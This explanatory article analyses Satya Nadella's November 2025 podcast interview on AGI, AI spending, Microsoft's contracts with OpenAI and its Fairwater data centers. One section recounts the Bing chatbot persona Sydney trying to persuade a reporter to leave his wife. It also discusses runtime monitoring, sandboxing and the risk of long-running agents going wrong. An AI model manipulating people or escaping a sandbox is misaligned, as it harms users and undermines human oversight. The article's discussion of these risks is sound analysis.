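# Satya Nadella's November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel on Fairwater, OpenAI and AGI

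## The interview, and what Nadella had said in February 2025

On 12 November 2025 the Dwarkesh Podcast released *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, an 87-minute interview with Microsoft's chief executive. The interviewers were Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the podcast, and Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and data centers. In Atlanta, Nadella and Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud and AI business, showed them around Fairwater 2, a new AI data center. The interview covered how Microsoft charges for AI, which companies will keep the profits, the models Microsoft builds for itself, its data centers and chips, its contract with OpenAI, and whether other countries will keep trusting American suppliers.

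The interview was probably recorded in the first week of November, just after Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed a new contract in October. Neither the podcast nor Microsoft gave a recording date, so this is inferred from two of Nadella's remarks in Dwarkesh Patel's transcript. He says that GitHub Universe, a conference for programmers, took place the previous week, and GitHub's *November '25 enterprise roundup* (2025) gives its dates as 28 and 29 October. He also says that Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI (MAI), the division that builds Microsoft's own models, will publish something "later this week". If he meant Suleyman's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), which came out on Thursday 6 November, the interview took place between 3 and 6 November.

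Microsoft has several stakes in AI. It is a hyperscaler, a company that runs cloud computing at very large scale for many customers, as Amazon and Google do. On its earnings call for the fourth quarter of fiscal 2026, Microsoft reported yearly revenue of more than $331 billion, with more than $100 billion from Azure, its cloud service. It has also invested in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, since July 2019, when Microsoft (2019) announced a first investment of $1 billion. And it sells software, such as Office and the Copilot assistants, that runs on OpenAI's models. OpenAI is Microsoft's supplier and its cloud customer, and Microsoft owns part of it.

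Training builds a model from data, and inference is running the finished model for users. Other companies' software usually calls a model through an API, an interface between programs. The software around a model, which gives it tools, data, memory and checks, is its scaffolding. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, which Nadella usually calls "open source". Capital spending, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets, here mainly data centers and chips. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people do. Suleyman describes another common definition that requires human performance at all tasks, which is stricter if "all" includes physical work.

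Nadella had appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast nine months earlier, in an interview released on 19 February 2025. Dwarkesh Patel conducted it alone and published the transcript as *Satya Nadella — Microsoft's AGI plan & quantum breakthrough*. It covered most of the subjects discussed in the November interview.

### Economic growth as the test of AGI

Dwarkesh Patel noted that Microsoft had reported $13 billion a year in AI revenue, which on its current trend would grow tenfold in about four years, and asked what the company would do with that much machine intelligence. Nadella began his answer with the growth test, arguing that if AI was going to be another Industrial Revolution, growth in gross domestic product should reflect it. He called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for a company to declare that it had reached AGI. In his view, the industries that used AI would gain more than the technology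 companies that sold it.

Nadella was imprecise about the growth rate. In the transcript, he asks for "10%, 7%, developed world, inflation-adjusted, growing at 5%", and a few sentences later he gives the benchmark as "the world growing at 10%". He may have meant two tests, 5% after inflation for rich countries and 10% for the world, though that leaves the 7% unexplained. The choice matters because an economy growing at 10% a year doubles in a little over seven years, compared with about fourteen at 5%.

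Either figure is far above what economists expected then or have seen since. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), in its *World Economic Outlook Update, January 2025*, had forecast world growth of 3.3% for both 2025 and 2026. In October 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), it expected growth that year of 3.1% worldwide and 2.1% in advanced economies, and it thought the AI boom was offsetting some of the damage from expensive oil. Nadella made the starting point sound worse than it was by putting growth in the developed world at 2% and suggesting that inflation brought this down to zero. The usual 2% is already net of inflation. The IMF table that the Australian Industry Group (2026) reprinted lists 1.9% for advanced economies in 2025 as real growth.

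A more basic problem with growth as a test of AGI is that it measures how widely people use a technology, and only indirectly what the technology can do. Nadella expected use to lag behind capability. Asked how fast companies would deploy capable AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), he said the hard part would be changing how people work. His example was a multinational's sales forecast. Before personal computers, staff sent figures around by fax and memo, and the forecast arrived perhaps just in time for the next quarter. Spreadsheets and email sped this up only once people had reorganized the process around them. If AI follows the same course, a system could meet the definition of AGI for years before the growth statistics moved. The test makes more sense as a guide to how much to invest, which is how the speakers went on to use it.

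### How much to build

Dwarkesh Patel took the 10% figure at its word. The world economy is worth about $100 trillion a year, he said, so growth of 10% would mean an extra $10 trillion of value every year:

0.10 × $100 trillion = $10 trillion

Next to that, the $80 billion he gave for Microsoft's spending looked small, and he asked whether it shouldn't be $800 billion. His round figure for the economy was fair, since the World Bank series in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* puts it at about $107 trillion in 2023. But the $10 trillion is all of a year's growth, and about $3.3 trillion of it would come anyway at the rate the IMF was forecasting. That leaves about $6.7 trillion to attribute to AI, which is still more than eight times the $800 billion, so the correction does little to justify the smaller budget. The calculation also assumes that computing power is the main bottleneck,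 and it leaves out how much of the gain a company like Microsoft could collect.

Nadella said "That is correct" but did not follow the argument to its conclusion. He said supply and demand have to meet at some point, and a company that looks only at supply can "go off the rails completely". He used inference revenue as a check because it showed that customers were paying to use what Microsoft had already built. Once last year's capital had turned into this year's demand, he was willing to invest again, "maybe exponentially even". Gizmodo's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella Pumps the Breaks on AI Hype* suggested that such remarks could lower expectations for the industry, though Nadella was mainly setting a condition for further spending rather than arguing against it.

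Dwarkesh Patel thought he saw a contradiction, because Microsoft had backed OpenAI in 2019, before it had Copilot or any other application to earn money from, and railway builders had not waited for ticket revenue either. Nadella replied, "There was a lot of money lost." When pressed on whether even some chance of a transformed economy justified spending hundreds of billions of dollars, he said he wanted computing capacity that could both train the next big model and serve it to customers, since a model that nobody can use at scale earns nothing back.

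He then forecast overbuilding, as in the dotcom years, with governments as well as companies putting in capital. Microsoft both builds data centers and leases them, and he was "thrilled" to be leasing a lot of capacity in 2027 and 2028, because the construction would bring prices down. This explains some of his calm about the railways, since their owners lost money, while companies that lease capacity benefit from a glut.

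Nadella's forecast that leases would get cheaper is in tension with what he said about demand. He expected agents to multiply the use of computing, because one person would start programs that started many more. He also expected cheaper AI to increase use. He had recently posted about Jevons' paradox, the observation that making a resource cheaper to use can raise total consumption of it. His evidence was India, where Microsoft had sold few database servers but found a far bigger market once customers could rent them and pay for what they used. Dwarkesh Patel doubted that price was holding people back. He already paid cents for a million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) and would rather pay a hundred times more for a smarter model. If Nadella was right about demand, leases would get cheaper only if construction outpaced it, and he gave no figures for either.

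### Where the profits would go

Nadella began his account of who would make money with a mistake Microsoft had made. In the 1990s the company saw that the web mattered and built a browser and a web server, but it missed search, which became the web's largest business. He concluded that working out where the money will be made is harder than spotting the technology.

For AI he named the hyperscalers first, and with the most confidence. He cited an idea he credited to "Sam and others" (Sam Altman is OpenAI's chief executive), that intelligence is the logarithm of computing power. If so, each equal step up in ability requires multiplying the computing power by the same factor, so an ever larger share of the effort goes into hardware. AI work also needs ordinary processors and storage alongside the specialized chips, and hyperscalers sell those too.

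Nadella was less sure about the models, but he did not expect one winner, because corporate buyers insist on more than one supplier. Investors had once told him that Amazon had already won the cloud, but Azure grew anyway. He expected open-weight models to limit the closed ones, much as open-source operating systems had limited Windows, and he thought governments would step in if the technology became as powerful as people claimed. He made an exception for consumer products, where a single company might dominate a category, and he thought ChatGPT had already reached "escape velocity".

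Dwarkesh Patel raised two objections. The first was that people could once have dismissed the cloud as "just a chip and a box", yet Microsoft and others earned excellent margins on it, so perhaps models would not become commodities either. The second was that a company with AGI could use it to build better AI, which would entrench its lead. Nadella answered the first by saying that "at scale, nothing is commodity", because running data centers in more than sixty regions takes know-how that competitors struggle to copy. This is a good defense of Azure but does not settle much about models, and a few minutes later he described machine intelligence as an abundant commodity for other industries to use. The two remarks are consistent if running the machines takes rare skill while the intelligence they produce gets cheap, which would benefit Microsoft greatly. He answered the second objection only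 by saying that models need storage and computing and so will always depend on a hyperscaler. But a lab whose AI speeds up its own research could rent all of that and still extend its lead over rivals.

Dwarkesh Patel also asked whether AI might turn Office into a commodity. Nadella expected many business applications to change fundamentally, because the rules they now contain would move into agents that work across several applications. He saw Office as the place where people would supervise those agents, and imagined a new kind of inbox in which millions of agents report exceptions and ask for instructions.

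### Cognitive labor and horses

Near the end, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether there would be "a thing which automates all cognitive labor", by which he meant anything a person can do on a computer. Nadella objected to the definition. He said cognitive labor is not a fixed quantity, since AI may automate today's but new kinds appear. He also distinguished the knowledge worker from the knowledge work. An agent can sort his email, he said, which frees him to review the three drafts that matter. As for whether AI would ever do that second job too, he said "It may", but by then "there will be a third thing".

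Dwarkesh Patel replied by comparing workers to horses, which still do better than cars on some terrain but are no longer employed in the millions. On this analogy, new tasks may keep appearing, as Nadella assumed, but people won't necessarily be the ones to do them, because a machine that can do whatever a person can do on a computer can do next year's tasks too. Nadella did not really answer this objection. He said that societies have prized this narrow kind of work for only about 200 years, and asked why people could not live alongside powerful cognitive machines and keep their own agency. That is a reason to think people could live well without such jobs, which is a different claim from the one about a third thing.

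Nadella had come closer to the worry earlier. Dwarkesh Patel had pointed out that tens of trillions of dollars in new value is comparable to all human wages, which he put at around $60 trillion, so AI would have to replace or supplement a vast amount of labor. Nadella agreed that a democracy cannot be stable with "a return on capital and no return on labor". He hoped societies would come to value other kinds of work, such as physical therapy, but admitted that this might be naive. If they didn't, he expected that to limit how far anyone could deploy AI.

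Dwarkesh Patel advertised the episode as explaining why Nadella "doesn't believe in AGI". A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*, quotes his answer about cognitive labor to support the same reading. A commenter agreed that this answer hinted at a disagreement with the concept, but read some of Nadella's other remarks differently. The transcript supports the weaker claim that Nadella rejected the definition and the milestone. When asked whether AI could do the higher-level task, he did not rule it out.

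### Liability, alignment and monitoring

Dwarkesh Patel introduced the subject of safety by quoting a 2017 book in which Nadella wrote of "birthing a new species" whose intelligence might have no upper limit, and asked whether he expected superhuman intelligence during his time as chief executive. Nadella replied that people own property, hold rights and bear liability, and he thought the biggest limit on powerful AI would be how legal systems adapt when people hand authority to machines. He said nobody can deploy such a system today unless a human accepts liability for it. An AI takeoff, meaning a rapid and uncontrolled rise in capability, might be a real problem, he said, but before that "the real problem will be in the courts".

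Some countries could have more permissive laws. Nadella accepted that there would be rogue states and criminals, and relied on the rest of the world to impose consequences, as it does now. This is the weakest part of his case, because liability deters a company like Microsoft, which has assets to lose and customers who can sue, more than it deters a government or a developer that uses a dangerous system internally and never sells it. Courts also mostly act after the harm is done.

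Dwarkesh Patel brought up Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that had tried to persuade a New York Times reporter to leave his wife. He said this was funny in a chatbot, but that agents that run for weeks and coordinate with each other could go wrong in the same way. Nadella replied that Microsoft would set aside computing power for alignment, the work of making a model's aims and behavior match what people intend. It would also monitor models while they ran, as it already monitors its ordinary software for faults and cyberattacks. He called some of this unsolved science and some of it engineering, and said that Microsoft itself would have to take on liability.

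Dwarkesh Patel then asked what minimum assurance Nadella would need before letting an agent do weeks of work inside a large company. Nadella named physical embodiment as one threshold. He also wanted guarantees that the agent would stay inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that models could already search the web, so they were outside the sandbox. Nadella fell back on controlling particular actions, such as whether the code an agent writes disappears once it has produced an answer or keeps running elsewhere. He did not say what evidence would be enough to let the agent start.

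## Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, before and after the interview

When Nadella dismissed declarations of AGI in February 2025, Microsoft had a practical reason to dislike them, because a declaration by OpenAI could end Microsoft's rights to its technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement to 2019, when OpenAI planned to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is too vague to settle a commercial dispute. In 2023 the companies added a financial test. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board found that OpenAI's AI could generate the maximum profits its investors were entitled to. Microsoft's share was then $92 billion. The AI did not need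 to have earned the money, but Microsoft had to approve the method of calculation. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft worried it would do so too early. Sole control by OpenAI fits the charter's definition better than the financial test, where Microsoft had some say.

The old contract reportedly also barred Microsoft from building AGI itself until 2030. Microsoft (2025) set out the commercial terms in January 2025. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models in its own products through 2030, OpenAI's API ran only on Azure, and each company paid the other a share of its revenue. Microsoft had just given up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity but kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it the chance to supply new capacity before turning to a rival.

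### The agreement of 28 October 2025

The new agreement accompanied OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI (2025) announced in identical statements that Microsoft held roughly 27% of the new company, a stake worth about $135 billion. That values OpenAI at about $500 billion. Fortune wrote that Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion, but bubbles.town, citing Microsoft's quarterly filing, reports that Microsoft had committed $13 billion and paid $11.8 billion of it by March 2026.

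Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032, two years longer than before, and covered models built after AGI, subject to safety guardrails that the companies did not describe. Its rights to research, meaning OpenAI's confidential methods for developing models, would last only until an expert panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Verified AGI would also end OpenAI's revenue-share payments, Microsoft's exclusive license and Azure's exclusivity on the API. Microsoft could therefore still lose a good deal if AGI were declared, but it would keep its rights to the models, which had been the main thing at risk.

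The panel was to check any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This protected Microsoft against a premature declaration, which OpenAI could save money by making. The announcement doesn't define AGI or say who chooses the experts, and the strength of that protection depends on both. A panel that applied the charter's definition could reach the opposite verdict on the same model from one that applied the 2023 profit test.

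OpenAI also committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, with no published timetable, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on later orders. These terms suited Nadella, who did not want Microsoft to be mainly OpenAI's host.

Finally, Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property (IP) to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, the resulting models would be subject to "compute thresholds", apparently limits on the computing power behind them. The companies described these as significantly larger than the systems that trained the leading models of the day, but gave no number. Guthrie said during the Fairwater tour that Microsoft tried to increase training capacity tenfold every 18 to 24 months. At that pace, Microsoft would reach even a limit a hundred times the size of 2025's systems in three or four years.

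### OpenAI's chip designs

Microsoft designs its own AI chips, the Maia series, and the interviewers wanted to know why it made so few. Dwarkesh Patel said that equipment accounts for 75% of the total cost of a data center, and that Nvidia takes a 75% margin on it. If both figures are right and Nvidia supplies all the equipment, its margin is more than half of the total:

0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56

Dylan Patel estimated that Google would make five to seven million of its own chips and Amazon three to five million, and that Microsoft's orders were far below either. Nadella replied that any new chip has to compete on total cost even with Nvidia's previous generation. He said a company with its own chip also needs its own model to run on it, or must generate or subsidize demand from others. He said the data for the Maia 200 chip looked great but did not share any of it. He planned to design Maia chips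 and MAI's models together, and also to draw on OpenAI's chip program.

Dylan Patel asked how much access Microsoft had to that program. "All of it," Nadella replied. Dylan Patel then asked whether consumer hardware was the only IP Microsoft did not have, and Nadella said, "That's it."

The October announcement supports Nadella's claim about the chips. It excludes OpenAI's consumer hardware from Microsoft's rights, but a data-center chip is not a consumer product. It also leaves IP related to data-center hardware and software out of the research category and states that Microsoft keeps those rights. Microsoft's rights to the chip designs therefore should not expire when its research rights do. The announcement is less clear about how long Microsoft can use the designs, because the 2032 date applies to "models and products" and there is no separate date for hardware.

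"That's it" is a less complete answer about OpenAI's IP as a whole. Microsoft had rights to the research methods in November 2025, but those rights would end after 2030 at the latest. The research category also includes models intended only for internal use or research. If OpenAI kept its strongest models to itself, Microsoft might lose its rights to them years before its rights to the released ones. But the same announcement excludes model weights (the trained parameters) from the research category, and the companies did not explain how the two provisions fit together.

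Microsoft also still has work to do once it has the designs. Nadella said it would first build OpenAI's systems for OpenAI's own use and then extend them. In April 2026, Microsoft still listed next-generation silicon among its joint projects with OpenAI.

### Using OpenAI's models and building MAI's

Nadella's plan for models relied on the same access. He intended to use OpenAI's models as fully as possible in Microsoft's products and to train them further on data that only Microsoft has. His example was Excel Agent, where Microsoft was teaching a GPT model to work directly with Excel's formulas and tools. The model could then find and fix its own faulty formulas, which it might miss if it worked only from an image of the spreadsheet.

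MAI would spend its computing power on what OpenAI's models did not already provide. Some of its work would be cheaper or faster models for particular products, such as the image model in Copilot and Bing, which Nadella believed ranked ninth on a public leaderboard. MAI would next build a single "omni-model" for text, images and audio, and it would also do long-term research toward superintelligence. Nadella was also willing to buy models from other companies, as Microsoft already did from Anthropic for GitHub Copilot.

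Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that MAI's latest text model ranked 36th on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. He asked why it was so far behind when Microsoft had the right to copy OpenAI's code or train its own models on the output of OpenAI's. Nadella answered that duplicating GPT would waste computing power. He said the text model was small, trained on only about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and had still debuted at around 13th, which he took as a sign of what MAI could do with more computing power. That is a fair inference about the team's competence, but the drop from 13th to 36th in about two months also shows how quickly a lab falls behind if it doesn't keep training larger models.

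Dylan Patel then asked what would happen in seven years, when Microsoft no longer had OpenAI's models. He said that the breakthroughs had come from OpenAI and Google and that Meta had spent more than $20 billion on talent, and he asked how anyone could be confident that Microsoft would reach the top five once it decided to spend. In the transcript that Dwarkesh Patel published, Nadella named senior people Microsoft had hired, among them Amar Subramanya, who had worked on Google's Gemini 2.5. He gave no budget and no date by which MAI should be able to stand alone. Instead, he cited Microsoft's freedom to use any suitable model, which assumes that somebody will still sell it a leading one.

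MAI's work since then has mostly followed the product side of the plan. On its earnings call for the quarter to March 2026, Microsoft said that MAI models were generating images in Bing and PowerPoint, and that it was working toward using another, Transcribe-1, for transcription in Copilot and Teams. It reported early efficiency gains in chip use of 67% for Transcribe-1 and up to 260% for Image-2, though these figures mean little without a baseline. It had also begun selling MAI models to outside companies such as Shutterstock. In June MAI released seven new models for tasks including image editing, speech and coding, according to *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The releases widen MAI's range but leave Dylan Patel's question about the frontier open.

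### What had to run on Azure

A few days before the interview, Nadella had said Microsoft's exclusivity covered OpenAI's "stateless" API calls. A stateless API keeps no memory between calls, so the customer's software has to send the model everything it needs each time. Dwarkesh Patel found this confusing, because the complicated tasks Nadella had been describing all need memory and storage. Nadella answered that OpenAI had two businesses. It could run its product, ChatGPT, on any cloud, but its API, the platform on which other companies build, had to run on Azure.

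When Dylan Patel suggested that OpenAI and a partner might build a stateful product together, Nadella said that "even that" would have to come to Azure. Dylan Patel then asked about a hypothetical case in which Salesforce and OpenAI train a model together, without going through an API, and deploy it on Amazon's cloud. Nadella said anything built under a custom agreement like that would also have to run on Azure, with a few exceptions such as the US government.

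The October announcement is more permissive. It allows OpenAI to develop some products jointly with third parties, and only the API products among them must run on Azure, while the rest can run on any cloud. If Salesforce's programs send requests to the shared model and receive answers, the result looks like an API product, which would make Nadella right. If the two companies sell a finished assistant that people use directly, as they use ChatGPT, it could probably run on Amazon. Dylan Patel had specified that there was no API, so his example fits the second case better.

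Nadella may have counted any outside product that calls an OpenAI model as an API product. The contract may also be stricter than the companies' summary of it. The October announcement does not contain the word "stateless", and the government exception covers only national security customers.

### OpenAI's deal with Amazon

Within four months, a case much like Dylan Patel's arose, with Amazon in place of Salesforce. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion in it, $15 billion at first and the rest when certain conditions were met. OpenAI would expand its existing $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, by $100 billion over eight years. The companies would develop custom models for Amazon's own applications, and AWS would become the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of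 agents.

The part that tested Microsoft's exclusivity was a "Stateful Runtime Environment" on Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers use AI models. OpenAI's *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) contrasts it with stateless APIs, which leave customers to work out how to store an agent's history, call its tools and resume an interrupted task. The environment would do all of this and carry the agent's memory and permissions from one step to the next.

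On the same day, Microsoft and OpenAI issued a joint statement that their agreement "always contemplated" such collaborations. The statement said Azure would remain the exclusive cloud for stateless APIs and would host any stateless calls that resulted from the work with Amazon. VentureBeat reported that Sam Altman repeated the point about exclusivity. The statement is hard to reconcile with Nadella's answer in November, unless he meant only that calls to the model must run on Azure, even if the rest of the product ran elsewhere.

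Microsoft and OpenAI were soon at odds again. In March, Reuters' *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Microsoft was considering suing Amazon and OpenAI over Frontier. Carey's *Microsoft Considers Legal Action Over $50 Billion Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal* (2026) quotes Microsoft's public response, in which the company again cited the joint statement's sentence on stateless APIs.

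So the stateless distinction was central to the dispute, and it was a poor boundary. A stateful service can store an agent's history and send the relevant parts to the model afresh at each step. The service as a whole is stateful and could run on Amazon, but the individual calls inside it may be stateless and therefore belong on Azure. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* describes the distinction as serving a legal purpose, since a runtime environment fell outside Microsoft's exclusive right. Runtime's *AWS and OpenAI come full circle* also describes the design as looking like a clever way around the contract, but quotes an AWS engineer, Anthony Liguori, who argued that keeping an agent's context in the cloud is more secure and makes it easier to chain agents together. Both motives could be real, but Liguori admitted that AWS had no equivalent product for the models of Anthropic, its closest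 AI partner until then, which suggests that engineering was not the only reason.

### The amendment of 27 April 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI ended the argument by changing the contract. On 27 April they announced an amendment that lets OpenAI serve all its products on any cloud (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. Microsoft will no longer pay OpenAI a revenue share. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share through 2030 at the same percentage, regardless of OpenAI's technological progress, up to a total cap. The companies did not publish the cap or the percentage, which The Decoder had earlier put at 20%.

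Microsoft thus gave up exclusivity in exchange for lower costs and more predictable income, which a declaration of AGI could no longer cut off. It remained OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and OpenAI's products would ship first on Azure unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need. Taken literally, the phrase requires both conditions, but Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, gives it the more natural reading that Microsoft is either unable or unwilling.

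One day after the restructuring, AWS launched limited previews of OpenAI's models, its Codex coding agent and the stateful environment, now called Bedrock Managed Agents, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI lands on AWS one day after Microsoft deal restructuring*. TechCentral.ie recounts that years earlier, before Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had feared that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff". Even after the AWS launch, OpenAI remained a huge customer of Microsoft.

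The amendment made two of Nadella's November statements out of date. OpenAI's API was no longer exclusive to Azure, and a custom product like the one in the Salesforce example no longer had to run there. His statement that Microsoft would have OpenAI's models for seven more years still held. The announcement neither contradicted nor confirmed his claim about chip designs.

It also did not mention the expert panel or the rights to research methods. Willison concluded from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause was dead. He is right about the payments, and exclusivity no longer depends on AGI because Microsoft has given it up. But under the October terms, verified AGI was also one of the two events that could end Microsoft's research rights, and the limits on its use of OpenAI's IP applied only until AGI was declared. If those terms survive, the panel still has a purpose.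 In their joint statement two months earlier, the companies had said that the contractual definition of AGI, which they have not published, and the process for judging it were unchanged.

When 陆 reviewed the relationship in August 2026, the April amendment was still the latest change to the contract. Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the fiscal year that ended in June, including its share of OpenAI's revenue. 陆 estimated that this could be about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue, although the AI revenue total is extrapolated from one quarter. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue. 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) still counted the $250 billion of planned Azure purchases.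 Even if the whole $10 billion had been for Azure, OpenAI would need more than six years to spend $250 billion at that rate.

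## Fairwater and how Microsoft decides what to build

The Atlanta building that Nadella and Guthrie showed the interviewers began operating in October 2025. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes it as the second of the company's Fairwater data centers, after one in Wisconsin. An ordinary cloud data center runs millions of separate programs for many customers. Microsoft designed Fairwater so that all the chips on a site can also work on a single job, such as training a large model.

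The chips are Nvidia's GB200 and GB300. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), each rack holds up to 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the processors that do most AI computing, and draws about 140 kilowatts. Liquid in a closed loop carries the heat away. The building has two stories because stacking the racks shortens the cables between them. Microsoft judged Atlanta's grid reliable enough to leave out backup generators and uninterruptible power supplies for the GPUs, which saved money and construction time.

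Microsoft keeps the exact size secret, and Guthrie would not tell Dylan Patel how many racks the building holds. Eliahou Ontiveros, Dylan Patel and Xie (2025), in *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*, SemiAnalysis's report on the company, estimate about 300 megawatts and more than 150,000 GPUs for each Fairwater GPU building. This fits Microsoft's own figures for a rack, if nearly all the power goes to the racks:

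300,000 kW ÷ 140 kW ≈ 2,140 racks, and 2,140 × 72 ≈ 154,000 GPUs

Microsoft and Dwarkesh Patel both write about "hundreds of thousands" of GPUs at each Fairwater. On these numbers, that fits a campus with several such buildings better than a single building.

### Training across several sites

Nadella said the building has about five million network connections. Guthrie added that it has almost as many optical links as all of Azure's data centers had two and a half years earlier. The GPUs need these links to stay synchronized during training. Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, explains in Microsoft's article that each GPU works on a slice of the training data and shares its results with all the others, and then they all update the model together. One slow link can therefore leave the rest of the GPUs idle.

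During the tour, Nadella mentioned two ways of dividing up a job. In model parallelism, each chip holds part of the model, so the chips must constantly exchange intermediate results. In data parallelism, each group of chips trains a complete copy of the model on different data. The groups only have to combine their updates, so this method works better over long distances. Light in a fiber takes at least five milliseconds to get from Atlanta to Milwaukee, but only about a microsecond to cross a building. A sensible arrangement would therefore split the model within a site and the data between sites, though neither Nadella nor Microsoft confirmed that Fairwater works this way.

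Guthrie said a one-petabit network would link Fairwater 2 to Fairwater 4, which was under construction nearby. A separate long-distance network of dedicated fiber, the AI WAN, runs to Wisconsin. Microsoft spread the sites out because no single location offered enough land and power. Its articles describe the two states as already connected, but Microsoft (2025) told investors on 29 October that the Wisconsin site would not go online until 2026. At the time of the interview, Microsoft was still only planning to run a training job across the Fairwater sites in both states.

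Guthrie's goal of ten times the training capacity every 18 to 24 months works out, per year, to:

10^(12/18) ≈ 4.6 times, or 10^(12/24) ≈ 3.2 times

He said Fairwater 2 would have ten times the capacity that trained GPT-5. By the next tenfold increase, the chips will have changed. Nadella's example was Nvidia's Vera Rubin Ultra, which will need very different power and cooling. He wanted to keep "scaling in time as opposed to scale once and then be stuck with it". He also used this argument in defending a decision that Dylan Patel thought had lost Microsoft its lead.

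### The pause

Dylan Patel said that Microsoft had been on course to overtake Amazon as the largest provider of computing infrastructure by 2028. In the second half of 2024, it stopped work on some sites and gave up others that it had planned to lease. Google, Meta, Amazon and Oracle took them. SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of Microsoft's 2028 capacity from 12–13 gigawatts to about 9.5. Patel told Nadella that Microsoft had "created a hyperscaler" in Oracle by refusing this business. Oracle had been a fifth of Microsoft's size, but he expected it to be larger than Microsoft by the end of 2027, with gross margins of about 35% on this business.

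Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Oracle's contracts with OpenAI, worth more than $420 billion, will bring it about $150 billion of gross profit, or $30 billion a year over five years. They say this would have raised Microsoft's annual gross profit of $194 billion by more than 18% if Microsoft had taken the contracts, but $30 billion is only about 15% of $194 billion. They also concede that OpenAI would have made up close to half of Azure's revenue within a few years, and that Oracle earns a return of about 20% on its AI capital, against 35–40% for Microsoft as a whole. However, they find that without the revenue share from OpenAI, Microsoft's own AI business does not do much better than Oracle's. These are all SemiAnalysis's estimates, from models it sells to investors.

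They doubt that Microsoft simply chose to give up the business. Oracle broke ground in Abilene, Texas, in May 2024 and was running part of the site by September 2025, while the first phase of the Wisconsin site was not running more than two years after construction began. OpenAI wanted capacity faster than Microsoft could supply it. If they are right, Nadella was partly defending the loss of a contract as if Microsoft had turned it down.

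### Nadella's reasons

Nadella wanted a fungible fleet, meaning data centers that can serve any model, customer or kind of AI work. His first reason for the pause was that he did not want to be "a hoster for one company". He expected any customer as large as OpenAI or Meta to eventually build its own data centers, leaving Microsoft with capacity it had designed for someone else. He also worried about depending on one model design, since one research breakthrough could make a specialized network layout useless.

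The second reason was that chips become outdated quickly. Nvidia had begun to release new generations faster, and Nadella did not want four or five years of depreciation on one generation. He said Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had advised him to build very fast, and that Microsoft had handed over the Atlanta site for a real workload about 90 days after getting it. If Microsoft can install chips that quickly, it has less need to order them far in advance.

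This is a good reason to delay buying chips, but a weaker one for giving up sites. On the October 2025 call, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that for the past few years the company had been short of space and power rather than chips. Space and power were what it gave up in the pause. Microsoft also evidently expects its data centers to outlast several generations of chips, since it announced in July 2026 that it would extend their estimated useful life from 15 to 25 years. That weakens a reply Nadella could make, that a hall designed for today's chips may not suit the next ones.

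Nadella's third reason was location. European Union rules had led Microsoft to create an "EU Data Boundary", which limits where it can send European customers' data. Dylan Patel pointed out that distance matters less as AI tasks get longer, because nobody notices a few extra milliseconds in a job that takes an hour. Nadella agreed about the delay but said the law still applied: "Europe won't let me round-trip to Texas". He might want to build in the United Arab Emirates, India or Europe instead. However, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues list the UK, the Nordic countries, India and Japan among the places where Microsoft gave up sites or slowed down, which data-residency rules can't explain.

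When the interview returned to sovereignty at the end, Dylan Patel called it "a bit of a scam" for semiconductors, since cars and refrigerators everywhere would still depend on chips from Taiwan. Nadella said that governments had learned to value resilience anyway, and that a multinational has to treat this as a requirement. Microsoft was building sovereign clouds in France and Germany and letting customers control their own encryption keys. He thought trust in American companies and institutions might matter more than the quality of their models. But a local data center gives only limited protection if an American company runs it. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities require the company to hand over data it controls, wherever it is stored, and the United States could also cut off the supply of new chips. By July 2026 Microsoft had also agreed to offer models from Mistral,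 a French AI company, on systems that customers could disconnect entirely from outside networks.

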